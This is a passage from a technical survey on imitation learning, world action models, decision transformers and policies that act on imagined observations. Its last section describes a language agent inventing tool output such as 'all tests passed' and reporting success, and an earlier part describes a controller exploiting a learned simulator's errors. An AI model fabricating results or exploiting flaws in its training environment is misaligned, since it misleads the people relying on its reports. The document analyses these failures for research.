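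*CausalWAM* (Cheng, Tang et al., 2026) proves that a policy can fit both the observations and the actions in its training recordings perfectly and still use more variables to choose actions than the demonstrator did. The proof assumes that a set of underlying variables produces each image and that only some of them cause the action. When a robot stacks blocks, for example, it should act on the positions of the blocks and ignore the tablecloth, but a model has to represent both to predict the image.

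They also prove that the problem disappears if training makes the policy base its actions on as few variables as the demonstrator used. The policy then acts on variables that carry exactly the same information as the true causes. The proof assumes that every combination of the variables is possible, so it doesn't cover a shortcut that always agrees with the true cause.

To apply the idea, Cheng and colleagues added a path to NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 that encourages each action to depend on a small part of the image and instruction. They kept the video and action losses unchanged. The average success rate on 17 simulated kitchen tasks was nearly double that of a version trained the same way without the path. The extra path may account for some of the gain, but the baseline already had an observation loss and still had much room for improvement.

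Training a network to predict the next frame can even reward it for repeating its previous action. In the altered Pong, the next frame shows the number of the action that the policy is choosing now. A network that predicts this frame before acting must guess its own action, and copying the number on the current frame is often a good guess. If the network chooses its action first and then predicts the frame, it can learn the correct causal direction, that actions determine the numbers, but neither loss requires it to use this knowledge when choosing an action.

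Models of how the world changes can also learn shortcuts. *Do-JEPA* (2026) tests a model that predicts the results of pushing a block. The paper adds an irrelevant input that has a correlation of 0.95 with the way the robot touches the block, then reverses the correlation at test time. The prediction error grew 2.9 times. In two runs, the model was trained to make the same prediction when only the irrelevant input changed, and this closed 72% and 85% of the gap.

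Detkov and Thomson (2026) found a subtler failure in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*. They built artificial worlds with 1,024 states in which the actions obey a rule, such as "right undoes left". The training data included most of the transitions, and the rest could be worked out from the rule. Networks trained to predict each next state fitted the data but got less than 1% of the missing transitions right. In 64% of their errors, they predicted the state that a different action would lead to, although the training data contradicted this almost everywhere. Hiding the intermediate states, so that the networks had to combine actions, raised accuracy to 96% for three kinds of rule.

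A good predictor can also be a poor basis for choosing actions. *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (2026) compares ways of further training existing video networks. In two of the networks, learning to infer the action between two frames made actions much easier to read from the internal representations. Learning to predict the next representation from the action did not produce the same gain.

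### Wrong causes or unfamiliar states

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) disputes the causal diagnosis and attributes these failures to covariate shift, which means that the policy's inputs at deployment differ from those in training. If a car brakes by mistake, its next input includes "brake" as the previous action, so it brakes again and soon reaches situations that never occurred in the demonstrations.

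They point out that de Haan and colleagues treat the previous state and action as a confounder even though the learner can observe both. If nothing relevant is hidden, behavior cloning recovers the demonstrator's policy, given unlimited data that cover every situation and a network able to represent that policy. The failure must then come from too little data or an inadequate network. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

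- **Easy:** the network can represent the demonstrator's policy, so more data solves the problem.
- **Goldilocks:** the network can't represent it exactly, but the demonstrator sometimes visits every state the learner will reach. Training can then use a simulator to find where the learner goes and correct for the shift, without asking the demonstrator for more actions.
- **Hard:** the network can't represent the policy, and the learner reaches states that no demonstrator visited. It then needs an expert to label those states.

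If a policy makes errors at a rate $\varepsilon$ on the demonstrator's states, the worst-case bound on its total errors over $T$ steps is $T^2\varepsilon$, compared with $T\varepsilon$ for training with a live expert. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the first bound allows an error at every step and the second allows one error in total. Spencer and colleagues found, however, that ordinary behavior cloning did very well on common benchmarks, which they place in the easy regime. They accept that a truly hidden cause would produce failures even with unlimited data.

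Each diagnosis implies something different about an observation loss:

| Source of the failure | Effect of an observation loss | Effect of more demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | helps if it teaches the network to recognize causes sooner | shrinks the advantage of the observation loss |
| States no demonstrator visited | may improve recognition, but supplies no correct actions there | helps only if they cover those states |
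| A visible shortcut | helps only if the policy stops using the shortcut | helps if the shortcut sometimes disagrees with the cause |
| A hidden cause | no help from the demonstrator's recordings alone | no help |

The two camps may be describing different shortcuts. *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026) varies the strength of a planted shortcut in a simplified model of audio and video generation. More training moved the model toward the true cause when the shortcut's correlation was 0.95 or less, but made it rely more on the shortcut when the correlation was perfect. The driver example falls under the first case, because copying fails at the 50 points where the action changes.

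### Evidence from other remedies

More data can't always remove a shortcut, as Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, proved in November. They study a frozen robot model that proposes an action $b$, and a human operator who sometimes takes over and performs $h$ instead. A small network learns the correction $h-b$, which the robot adds to later proposals. If the network can read $b$, it can make its own estimate of the operator's action, $\hat h$, and output $\hat h-b$. The robot then performs

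$$b + (\hat h-b) = \hat h,$$

and the large model's proposal disappears. If the model proposes moving 10 mm, the operator would move 12 mm and the small network estimates 9 mm, the robot moves 9 mm and does worse than it would have without the correction.

Guo and colleagues prove that, for any training set, the optimal correction cancels the frozen model's proposal and turns the whole system into an ordinary behavior clone. This doesn't imply that the clone must perform badly, since a capable network with enough data could learn the task. But the correction network is small and trains on few takeovers. In a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, the frozen model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Success fell to 40.0% with a correction network that received the proposal as input, and rose to 95.0% with one that received only the size of the proposed movement. Simply adding an observation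 loss would leave the optimum for the actions unchanged, so the network could still cancel the proposal.

Hiding an input doesn't always stop a policy from using a shortcut. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone policy copied the last velocity command, and when the researchers withheld it, the policy relied on the measured velocity instead. Wen and colleagues tried to remove the previous action from the policy's internal representation. They trained a second network to recover that action from the representation, and trained the policy to prevent this. The second network also received the current action, so the policy had no reason to discard information that the two actions share.

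Human gaze can show which parts of an image matter to the person acting, information that an ordinary observation loss lacks. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked while they played Atari games and drove in a simulator. They added a loss that pushes the network's internal activity toward those regions, and their Atari tests included games with the previous action printed on the screen. The improvement over behavior cloning was 179% larger than the next best method's in Atari and 76% larger in driving. The method relies on irrelevant details not attracting the demonstrator's gaze, which won't always be true.

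Copying may not be the main problem in newer policies. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares how well the previous action predicts the next one in policies and in demonstrations. Policies that output an action directly depended on the previous action more than the demonstrators did, as expected under the copycat account. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by removing noise, depended on it far less. Torne and colleagues therefore trained diffusion policies to predict past actions as well as future ones, which is nearly the opposite of the remedy that Wen and colleagues used. The average success rate of policies with long histories tripled.

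Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, found that part of this gain came from freezing the image encoder. After training nearly 200 policies, they concluded that long histories do less damage than earlier work suggested. The performance gap between long and short histories shrank with more demonstrations, and a different network design helped when data were limited. They suspect the damage comes from overfitting followed by covariate shift, which supports Spencer and colleagues' diagnosis, but say no one has rigorously established how far causal confusion affects diffusion policies. Many world action models also generate actions by removing noise, so a cure for copying might not address these models' main weakness.

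### The nearest direct test

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether predicting the future removes a different shortcut, one deliberately built into the training data. During training, a simulated robot saw one group of tasks only from the left and another only from the right. At test time, the researchers swapped the camera positions. A policy that had learned to infer the task from the viewpoint would then carry out the wrong task, regardless of the instruction.

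| Training | Success at the requested task | Reliance on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 0 | 0.73 |
| With ordinary future prediction | 0 | 0.65 |
| With future targets that exclude the viewpoint | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Same, with viewpoint also removed from the current representation | 0.58 | 0.05 |

Ordinary future prediction barely helped, even though that policy also trained on data with varied viewpoints and backgrounds. The first two rows differ in this extra data, so they don't isolate the effect of the observation loss. The second and third rows are a better comparison because they share an architecture and the extra data. The small benefit from ordinary prediction makes sense because the next image comes from the same camera, so knowing the viewpoint helps to predict it.

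On a real robot, the policy trained only on actions followed the instruction in 29.7% of swapped tests. Training with future targets that excluded the viewpoint raised this to 80.2%, but producing the targets from the current image worked just as well (83.3%). Neither of these two policies followed the shortcut in any test. Excluding the viewpoint from the targets therefore cured this confusion even when the policy did not have to predict the future.

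The evidence about copying in language agents is weaker. In the earlier terminal experiment, the larger agents kept repeating commands after supervised training, with or without an observation loss. Predicting the terminal's output didn't prevent the repetition, though it may have had causes other than copying.

No published study appears to compare joint and action-only training with a planted past-action shortcut. The altered Pong would suit such a study well. Researchers could train the same network on the same demonstrations with and without an observation loss, while the number on the screen shows either the previous action or a random one. If predicting frames cures copying, the observation loss should reduce the harm from showing the previous action.

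Two more versions would help explain the result. One would leave the number out of the prediction target, so that the observation loss couldn't reward the network for guessing it. The other would train the network to predict frames from the wrong moments, similar to the mismatched observations that *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) uses as a control for language agents. If training on the wrong frames still helped, the benefit wouldn't come from learning what actions do.

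The researchers should also change the number by hand on the demonstrator's own frames. If the policy's action changes too, it relies on the shortcut, and covariate shift can't explain the change because the policy hasn't acted yet. If the action stays the same but the policy still fails when it plays, unfamiliar states are the more likely cause. Repeating the test with more demonstrations would show whether the observation loss removes the shortcut or only lets the network stop using it with fewer demonstrations.

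## Decision transformers, luck and self-delusion

Unlike ordinary imitators, a decision transformer takes as input the total reward its user wants. This lets one network imitate good or bad behavior on request, but it can also make the network take bad gambles, no matter how much data it trains on.

### Asking for a return

Chen and colleagues, who introduced the method, label each step of a recording with its return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. At each step $t$, the network reads the return-to-go $\hat R_t$ and the state $s_t$, and then predicts the action $a_t$. The loss is that of behavior cloning, except that the policy sees the returns-to-go up to that step as well as the history $h_t$:

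$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, \hat R_{1:t}).$$

During training, the labels are calculated in hindsight from complete recordings. At deployment nobody knows the return yet, so the user enters a desired one. If the user asks for 90 and the first action earns 10, the next label is 80.

The decision transformer is trained only to predict actions, so its errors can't come from a loss on observations. They don't depend on the transformer architecture either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a simpler network with the same kind of input matches the decision transformer on most simulated locomotion tasks.

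The method can work well when the world is predictable. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, an agent had to pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the third, and was rewarded only at the door. The training recordings were 10,000 random attempts, about 3% of them successful. A decision transformer asked for success reached the door 94.6% of the time, compared with 1.6% for ordinary cloning. Cloning only the successful recordings did just as well, at 95.1%, so on this task the label mainly served to pick out the successes. The label helped more when data was scarcer. In the Atari game Breakout, the decision transformer scored 268, compared with 139 for cloning all the recordings and 29 for cloning the best tenth.

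### How luck enters the request

Suppose a safe action returns 1. A gamble returns 5 with probability 0.2 and −5 otherwise, for an average of $0.2 \times 5 - 0.8 \times 5 = -3$. The demonstrators choose each action half the time and average −1. Every recording with a return of 5 contains the gamble, so a decision transformer asked for 5 always gambles and averages −3. It would still always gamble if the demonstrators had gambled in only one of a thousand recordings.

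*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) applies to returns the same rule that an inverse model uses for futures. The policy multiplies the demonstrators' probability for each action by how often that action led to the requested return, divided by how often the demonstrators reached that return overall. For a return of 5, this factor is $0.2/0.1 = 2$ for the gamble and 0 for the safe action. The factor does not depend on how much is lost in the other 80% of gambles, so the policy would still choose the gamble if the loss were 500.

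Requesting a return of 5 treats luck as something the policy can choose. In every recording with that return, the gamble won, so selecting those recordings selects the world's responses as well as the player's actions. A policy can copy the actions but, as Russo puts it, "cannot re-create the luck".

Asking for less would solve the problem here, since a request for 1 leads to the safe action. But it isn't a general remedy. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example with a safe action that pays 1 and two gambles. One of the gambles also pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If demonstrators choose evenly among the three actions, a third of the recordings with a return of 1 come from that gamble. A policy asked for 1 therefore averages

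$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) = -0.17.$$

More data only makes the policy match these proportions more closely.

This is consistent with Russo's proof that conditioning on success never lowers the success rate, because a higher success rate may not mean a higher average return. If success means "a return of 5", always gambling has the highest success rate. Russo also describes a definition of success under which the success rate rises with the average return. It rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then marks each recording a success with probability equal to its rescaled return. In the first example, the safe action becomes a success 60% of the time and the gamble 20%. Conditioning on success then chooses the safe action 75% of the time and raises the average return from −1 to 0.

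Stricter definitions of success can work better, up to a point. Russo simulates a choice among 100 slot-machine arms, of which 99 pay 0.5 on average but vary widely, and one reliably pays about 0.9. Raising the payout that counts as a success at first makes the policy favor the reliable arm more strongly. When the threshold is too high, the volatile arms exceed it more often than the reliable arm does, and the resulting policy does worse than choosing at random.

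### When asking for a return works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the average return falls short of the request by at most

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The world departs from its usual response to an action with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the recordings from each starting state reach the requested return. The user must also subtract each reward from the requested return as the reward arrives.

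For a single step with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the shortfall is at most 0.04 if half the recordings reach the requested return. If only 1% do, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Users usually want returns that are rare in the recordings, where even a little randomness can cause the largest shortfall.

Sometimes no request leads to the best policy. Suppose one action succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, but the demonstrators choose the better one only 10% of the time. Each action then produces half of the successes, since $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.9 \times 0.1$. The policy can be asked only for success or failure. When asked for success, it picks each action half the time and succeeds 50% of the time, which is much better than the demonstrators' 18% but far below the possible 90%.

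If nothing in the world is random, a high return can't be due to luck, but it may still be too rare to learn from. In one example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with the length of the task. Return conditioning also does poorly on tasks like the earlier mazes, where no single recording shows a complete solution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this the central limitation. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' tests, however, the decision transformer did best on a pen-handling task with only 25 human demonstrations.

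### Detecting luck by predicting outcomes

A joint model trained on the recordings without return labels would learn that the gamble wins 20% of the time, which is enough to calculate the gamble's average of −3 and reject it. Chen and colleagues trained a variant of their model to predict the return in the key-and-door task, and its estimate changed with events such as picking up the key. The ordinary decision transformer doesn't use such an estimate to choose an action.

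An observation loss alone would not help a decision transformer, because the requested return is part of its input. In the recordings labeled 5, every gamble won, so a model asked for 5 would predict a win with certainty. This resembles self-delusion, but the misleading evidence is the user's request, not the model's own action. Unlike the game with a prize and a frog, the gamble also involves no hidden knowledge, because nobody knows how it will turn out.

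Comparing the model's forecasts with and without the return label would reveal the role of luck. The model gives the gamble a 100% chance of winning with the label and 20% without it, while the two forecasts for the safe action agree. If the action is known to be the gamble, the return provides another 0.72 bits of information about the outcome. Neither an action loss nor an observation loss trains a model to make this comparison, so it has to be built in.

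### Removing luck from the label

Paster and colleagues prove that a policy can reliably reach a requested goal only if knowing the goal in advance would not change the odds of the world's responses. Their method, ESPER, looks for labels with this property in three steps:

1. A network sorts the recordings into groups. Its loss favors groups that help predict the player's actions and penalizes groups that help a second network predict the next state.
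2. Another network estimates the average return of each group.
3. A decision transformer trains with this average as its label, in place of the return that each recording happened to reach.

In the first example, all gambles, whether won or lost, would ideally fall into one group labelled −3, and the safe actions into another labelled 1. Requesting the highest available label, 1, then leads to the safe action.

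Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a decision transformer and with conservative Q-learning, an established method that estimates the value of each action from recordings. They used their gambling example, a game of Connect Four against an opponent with a random weakness in one column, and a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048. These are the best average scores, out of a possible 1, over three training runs:

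| Task | Decision transformer | ESPER | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The paper's discussion gives the decision transformer at most 0.2 in Connect Four, so the size of that gap is uncertain. On 2048, increasing the data twentyfold, to five million steps, did not improve the decision transformer, as the theory predicts. ESPER came closer to the requested return with more data.

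ESPER predicts observations only to find better labels, and the policy it deploys is still trained only to predict actions. ESPER depends on a reasonably accurate model of the world, and Paster and colleagues warn that its opposing losses can be sensitive to training settings.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, replace the return with a learned summary $z$ of the rest of the recording. They require

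$$I(r_t; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(s_{t+1}; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward, $s_{t+1}$ the next state and $I$ the mutual information. The summary may therefore reveal what the player will do, but not how the world will respond. It could record "gamble" but not "gamble and win". At deployment, the system samples many summaries, estimates the average return that goes with each, and acts on the best one. Yang and colleagues prove that with exact training the policy achieves the average it predicts.

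They tested this on the two-action problem in which successes come equally from both actions. Return conditioning chose evenly between the actions, while their method came close to the best possible score at every setting. On FrozenLake, a grid puzzle in which the player often slips sideways, their method and the decision transformer did about equally well when the recordings were good. When 70% of the recorded actions were random, the decision transformer barely beat ordinary cloning, while their method still learned a reasonable policy. Neither method can join parts of different recordings.

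Yang and colleagues also criticize ESPER for overlooking random rewards and for giving two different behaviors the same label if their averages match. They give a counterexample to its theorem in which a player makes two binary choices and one group contains the sequences 0-0 and 1-1. A policy that sees only the current state and the group will choose 0 or 1 at random both times, so it can produce 0-1, which isn't in the group. This can't happen if the policy remembers its first choice, as it does in the theorem Paster and colleagues state.

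*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) introduces a method that relabels recordings before training a decision transformer on them, to make the transformer more robust in games with an opponent and random events.

### Correcting delusions by retraining

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) study two errors that a perfect predictor can still make when it acts. They demonstrate one of these, self-delusion (which they call auto-suggestive delusion), with a padlock of 15 switches. The code for the first ten switches is the same in every game, but the code for the last five changes each time. The recorded experts know the whole code, so they flip only the switches that are wrong.

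In a smaller version with three secret switches, the model has tried only four of the eight possible settings after flipping each switch once. Yet it predicts with near certainty that the lock is now open, because an expert who flipped all three would have had a reason to. Unlike Chen and colleagues' model, this one is trained to predict results as well as actions, so the delusion appears in its forecasts.

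Douglas and colleagues then trained the model on its own attempts, labeled with the actual outcomes. In those attempts, the model's choices carry no information about the secret code, so the frequencies it learns are correct for its own actions. On the 15-switch padlock, the divergence between its forecasts and the true probabilities fell from 1.39, the value for being certain of an event that happens a quarter of the time, to 0.18. The share of padlocks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so correcting the belief did not by itself make the search much better.

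The other error, which they call predictor-policy incoherence, can occur without hidden information. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, and any other sequence that starts with a diamond loses. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows. Random players who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because most of them choose a heart later. A model trained on these players and asked to win starts with a diamond only a third of the time, because it picks its first card as if a random player were going to pick the rest. If it did start with a diamond, it would choose two more and win every time.

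Retraining corrects this as well, because the recordings then show how the model itself finishes the game:

| Policy | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 50% | 37.5% |
| Model asked to win | 33% | 67% |
| After one round of retraining | 50% | 75% |
| After two rounds | 67% | 83% |
| After three rounds | 80% | 90% |

Like Brun and Sun, Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy if the starting policy sometimes takes every action. They tested the idea on tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, with a model trained on all 255,168 possible games. When asked to win, the model averaged 0.71 points per game moving first, counting a draw as half a point. Two rounds of training on its own games raised this to 0.83. Their measure of incoherence fell after the first round, then rose slightly above its starting value after the second. They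 expect incoherence to vanish only in the limit, so the experiment supports the improvement in play more strongly than the explanation for it.

Both demonstrations use small models and simple games. The proof that retraining removes delusion assumes the model gets real feedback from the environment. A model trained on results it generated itself would only repeat its wrong predictions.

### Fine-tuning on new attempts

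Retraining on real outcomes corrects false beliefs about the world, but it doesn't fix a badly chosen target return. Suppose we ask the decision transformer from the first example for a return of 5, and it gambles 1,000 times, winning about 200 and losing about 800. If we then label each attempt with the return it reached, the attempts labeled 5 are still all gambles. A policy retrained on them and asked for 5 will gamble again.

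The online decision transformer, a 2022 extension of the method, trains this way. The policy is given a request for a high return, the request is then replaced with the return it reached, and supervised learning continues on the relabeled data. Luo and Zhu (2026), in *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients*, found that this relabeling interferes with reinforcement learning. Methods such as GRPO compare an action's probability under the new and old policies. If the policy acted on a request for 100 and the request is relabeled as 20, the comparison uses probabilities for a request the policy never received, and training becomes unstable.

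They kept the original request and trained with GRPO alone. They also made the policy restart from the same state several times, so that differences in reward reflected its next few actions. These are average scores over three runs:

| Recordings used before fine-tuning | No fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning | Supervised plus some reinforcement learning | GRPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots, random actions | 12.7 | 20.1 | 82.3 | 106.7 |
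| Walking robots, mediocre actions | 59.9 | 85.1 | 111.2 | 129.6 |
| Robot hand | 13.6 | 8.1 | 97.9 | 109.2 |
| Mazes | 57.5 | 76.5 | 99.5 | 96.9 |

Supervised fine-tuning alone added only about 7 points after random recordings, and it lowered the average score on the robot hand. GRPO needed several to tens of times as many simulator interactions, but far fewer network updates.

Imitation and reinforcement learning are closer than they appear in this table. Russo proves that if a policy imitates its own successes and collects new attempts after every small update, each update points in the same direction as one from REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. In practice, the two methods differ largely in how often the policy collects new attempts and what counts as success.

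These robot simulations contain little randomness, so Luo and Zhu's results don't show how well fine-tuning corrects a preference for lucky outcomes. In principle it should, because reinforcement learning scores the gamble by its average return of −3, whatever return the user requested. But a policy that always gambles never tries the safe action, so it provides no data for comparing that action with the gamble. The policy needs some randomness in its choices, which Luo and Zhu encourage by adding a term to the objective that keeps its entropy from falling too low.

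## Acting on observations that never happened

The padlock model in the previous section predicted that the lock was open when it usually wasn't, and training on real outcomes corrected the prediction. Some policies act on observations that a model generated, before any real outcome arrives. A robot policy can predict future observations and choose actions to match them. A developer can train a policy or plan its actions inside a learned simulator, so that every observation used to make a decision comes from the simulator. A language agent can write a tool's output itself and continue as if the tool had run.

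An action-only robot policy doesn't generate imagined futures, so it can't be misled by one. It faces the second risk only if someone trains it in a learned simulator. Every language agent faces the third risk, whether or not it was trained with an observation loss, because a language model can write any text, including observations that never happened.

### When an imagined future spoils a good action

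Utility-WAM measures the first risk most cleanly, by running the same weights with and without an imagined future. Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained one network in two modes, and the actions could read the future frames in only one of them. They tested both modes on the same scenes with the same random seeds.

The imagined future raised average success by 0.8 points on LIBERO and lowered it by 0.8 points on RoboTwin 2.0. The gain on LIBERO came mainly from its long tasks, which improved by 2.4 points. On RoboTwin, 21 of the 50 tasks got worse, but 19 of those lost at most 2.5 points. The other two lost 54 and 34. The same two tasks also suffered in the versions of Fast-WAM that generate a future, although those versions were trained separately:

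| Change in success with an imagined future | Utility-WAM's base model | Fast-WAM, video and actions together | Fast-WAM, video first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press Stapler | −54.0 | −42.5 | −40.0 |
| Place Can Basket | −34.0 | −33.5 | −37.5 |
| Open Microwave | −1.5 | −45.0 | 0.0 |

These models all use closely related designs, so the tasks may not be the problem. In *When to Trust Imagination*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Motus, which also predicts video and actions together. Motus pressed the stapler in 96% of attempts in uncluttered scenes.

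Some arithmetic shows how even a helpful hint can do harm. Let $r$ be the demonstrator's action minus the action the robot would take without a future, and let $\Delta$ be the change that the imagined future makes. The squared error then falls by

$$\|r\|^2 - \|r-\Delta\|^2 = 2\langle r, \Delta\rangle - \|\Delta\|^2.$$

If the robot would have stopped 2 mm short of its target, moving it 3 mm farther leaves an error of 1 mm, but moving it 5 mm farther leaves an error of 3 mm, which is worse than no change. A small overshoot matters more when the target is a stapler than when it is a large box.

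Zhang, Lin and colleagues corrected these changes by adding a small network (an adapter) and leaving the original weights unchanged. For each training example, they ran the original network without a future, with its own imagined future, and with the real future from the recording. If the real future made the action output at least 5% more accurate, the adapter learned to reproduce the change that the real future had caused. Otherwise, it learned to stay close to the output without a future. They added a penalty whenever the corrected output was worse than the output without a future.

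The adapter cut the loss on Press Stapler from 54 points to 6 and on Place Can Basket from 34 to 14. Average success on RoboTwin rose from 91.1% to 92.8%, compared with 91.9% without a predicted future. An adapter trained only to copy the demonstrated actions changed average success by at most 0.3 points, so the extra parameters don't explain the gain.

They then added a gate, a second small network that uses the present scene to determine whether to generate a future. The system generated one for 87% of decisions on LIBERO but only 24.5% on RoboTwin, and success rose slightly further, to 98.9% and 93.3%. On a real two-armed robot, the full system succeeded in 53 of 60 attempts and Fast-WAM in 43. A fairer comparison is with the original weights running without a future, which succeeded in 47, and that difference of six could be due to chance.

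### Policies trained inside a learned simulator

A robot that acts on a video model's predictions will go wrong about as often as the model gets something important wrong. A policy trained to maximize reward inside a learned simulator can go wrong more often, because training reinforces actions that exploit the simulator's errors.

In an early demonstration, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*) trained a network to imitate a level of the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player, then trained a small controller entirely inside the imitation. The controller scored well, but *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that it had learned to extinguish the fireballs, which is impossible in the real game. To counter this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the imitation more random by raising its sampling temperature. At a very low temperature, the simulated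 monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. At higher temperatures, the simulated game was harder and the controller could rely less on its flaws. *World Models* (2018), their earlier account of the work, reports that controllers that did well at higher temperatures generally did better in the normal setting too.

Even a simulator with no systematic bias can overestimate the reward of the action that a search selects. Suppose ten actions are equally good, and the simulator's errors about their values are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest of the ten predictions will exceed the true value by about $1.5\sigma$ on average. With a hundred actions, the excess is about $2.5\sigma$, so the predicted reward of the selected action becomes less reliable as the search considers more actions.

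Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recordings without trying anything new, is especially vulnerable because no real attempt exposes the error. *MOPO* (2020) introduced a widely used defense. It trains a policy inside a learned model with the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ estimates how uncertain the model is about taking action $a$ in state $s$. Here $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution and has nothing to do with the weight on an observation loss.

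The penalty works if it is large enough to cover the model's errors. Every policy's penalized return in the model, $\tilde J(\pi)$, is then no higher than its real return, $J(\pi)$. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest penalized return, it follows that for any other policy $\pi$,

$$J(\hat\pi) \ge \tilde J(\hat\pi) \ge \tilde J(\pi).$$

The chosen policy, $\hat\pi$, therefore does at least as well in reality as any alternative's penalized score. This guarantee is useful when an alternative stays where the model is accurate, because its penalty is then small. If the best policy depends on unfamiliar actions, the guarantee is too weak to show how close $\hat\pi$ comes to it.

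The earlier player goes left 99% of the time, so the model has plenty of data showing that going left opens the door 90% of the time. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that going right opens the door 95% of the time, when the truth is 20%, and that its uncertainty about going right is 0.3. Without a penalty for uncertainty, a planner trying to open the door will go right. With $\lambda = 1$, going right scores 0.65 and going left about 0.90, so the planner correctly goes left. Now suppose the goal is a closed door, and the model correctly predicts that going right leaves it closed 80% of the time, but is just as uncertain. With $\lambda = 3$, going right scores −0.10 and going left about 0.10, so the planner is too cautious and chooses the worse action.

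Nobody knows the model's true error in practice, so developers usually train several models on the same recordings and measure how much their predictions differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that this disagreement is meant to capture ignorance due to limited data, not randomness in the world. The original method didn't fully separate the two. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), it used only an estimate of the randomness, and later researchers tried other measures. Disagreement also can't reveal a mistake that every model makes. The penalty has nonetheless spread to robotics, where *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines it with a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

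Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied where learned video simulators go wrong. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 simulated tasks and found that its errors were concentrated in situations with little training data. They describe three kinds of error:

- The image encoder replaces an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one, such as a new maze redrawn with the walls of an old one.
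- The predicted future hardly depends on the action.
- Something impossible happens partway through a sequence, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Three signs that a prediction may be wrong can be measured without labels or extra training: the predicted image changes when the model decodes and re-encodes it, the prediction keeps shifting during denoising, or different random seeds give different futures. All three also increase with motion in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divided each by the typical amount of motion. Each then had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the model's prediction error on held-out recordings.

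They also used the first warning sign to choose which new data to collect. For ten unfamiliar tasks, they trained the model further on 50 new trajectories per task and then used it to plan:

| Additional data | Average planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Robot does nothing | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen to provoke errors | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
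| All of these | 0.390 |

Data from random actions made the predicted images far more accurate but lowered the planning score, so better predictions don't always make a simulator more useful for choosing actions. Each score comes from only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain, and even the best score is well below the maximum of 1. These results are stronger evidence that errors can be predicted than that they can be prevented.

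The explanation does fit the earlier finding that Cosmos Policy, whose demonstrations contained few failures, predicted success for most failing actions.

### Tool output that no tool produced

A language agent's commands and the terminal's responses are tokens in one sequence, and the same network can generate either. Special tokens separate the two. When the agent finishes a command, it produces a token that ends its turn. The surrounding software then stops generation, runs the command, and inserts the real output between markers for a tool's turn before the agent continues.

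In the lost-website example, the agent could write `git reflog` and, without ending its turn, invent a plausible list of recent commits. If it then tried to recover a commit from that list, the terminal would probably reject the command because the invented hash would match no real commit. But an agent that invents "all tests passed" and reports success may never run another command that could expose the error.

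Invented output does harm even if the agent predicts the world perfectly. Suppose an agent goes left in the door game and, instead of looking, writes down an outcome sampled from the correct probabilities. It writes "open" 90% of the time, and the door really is open 90% of the time, but independently. The note matches the door in only

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$$

of games. Always writing "open" would match in 90%, and looking would match in all of them. The text also stays in the history, where it looks like evidence. DreamZero avoids the equivalent problem by replacing imagined images with real ones after each stretch of movement.

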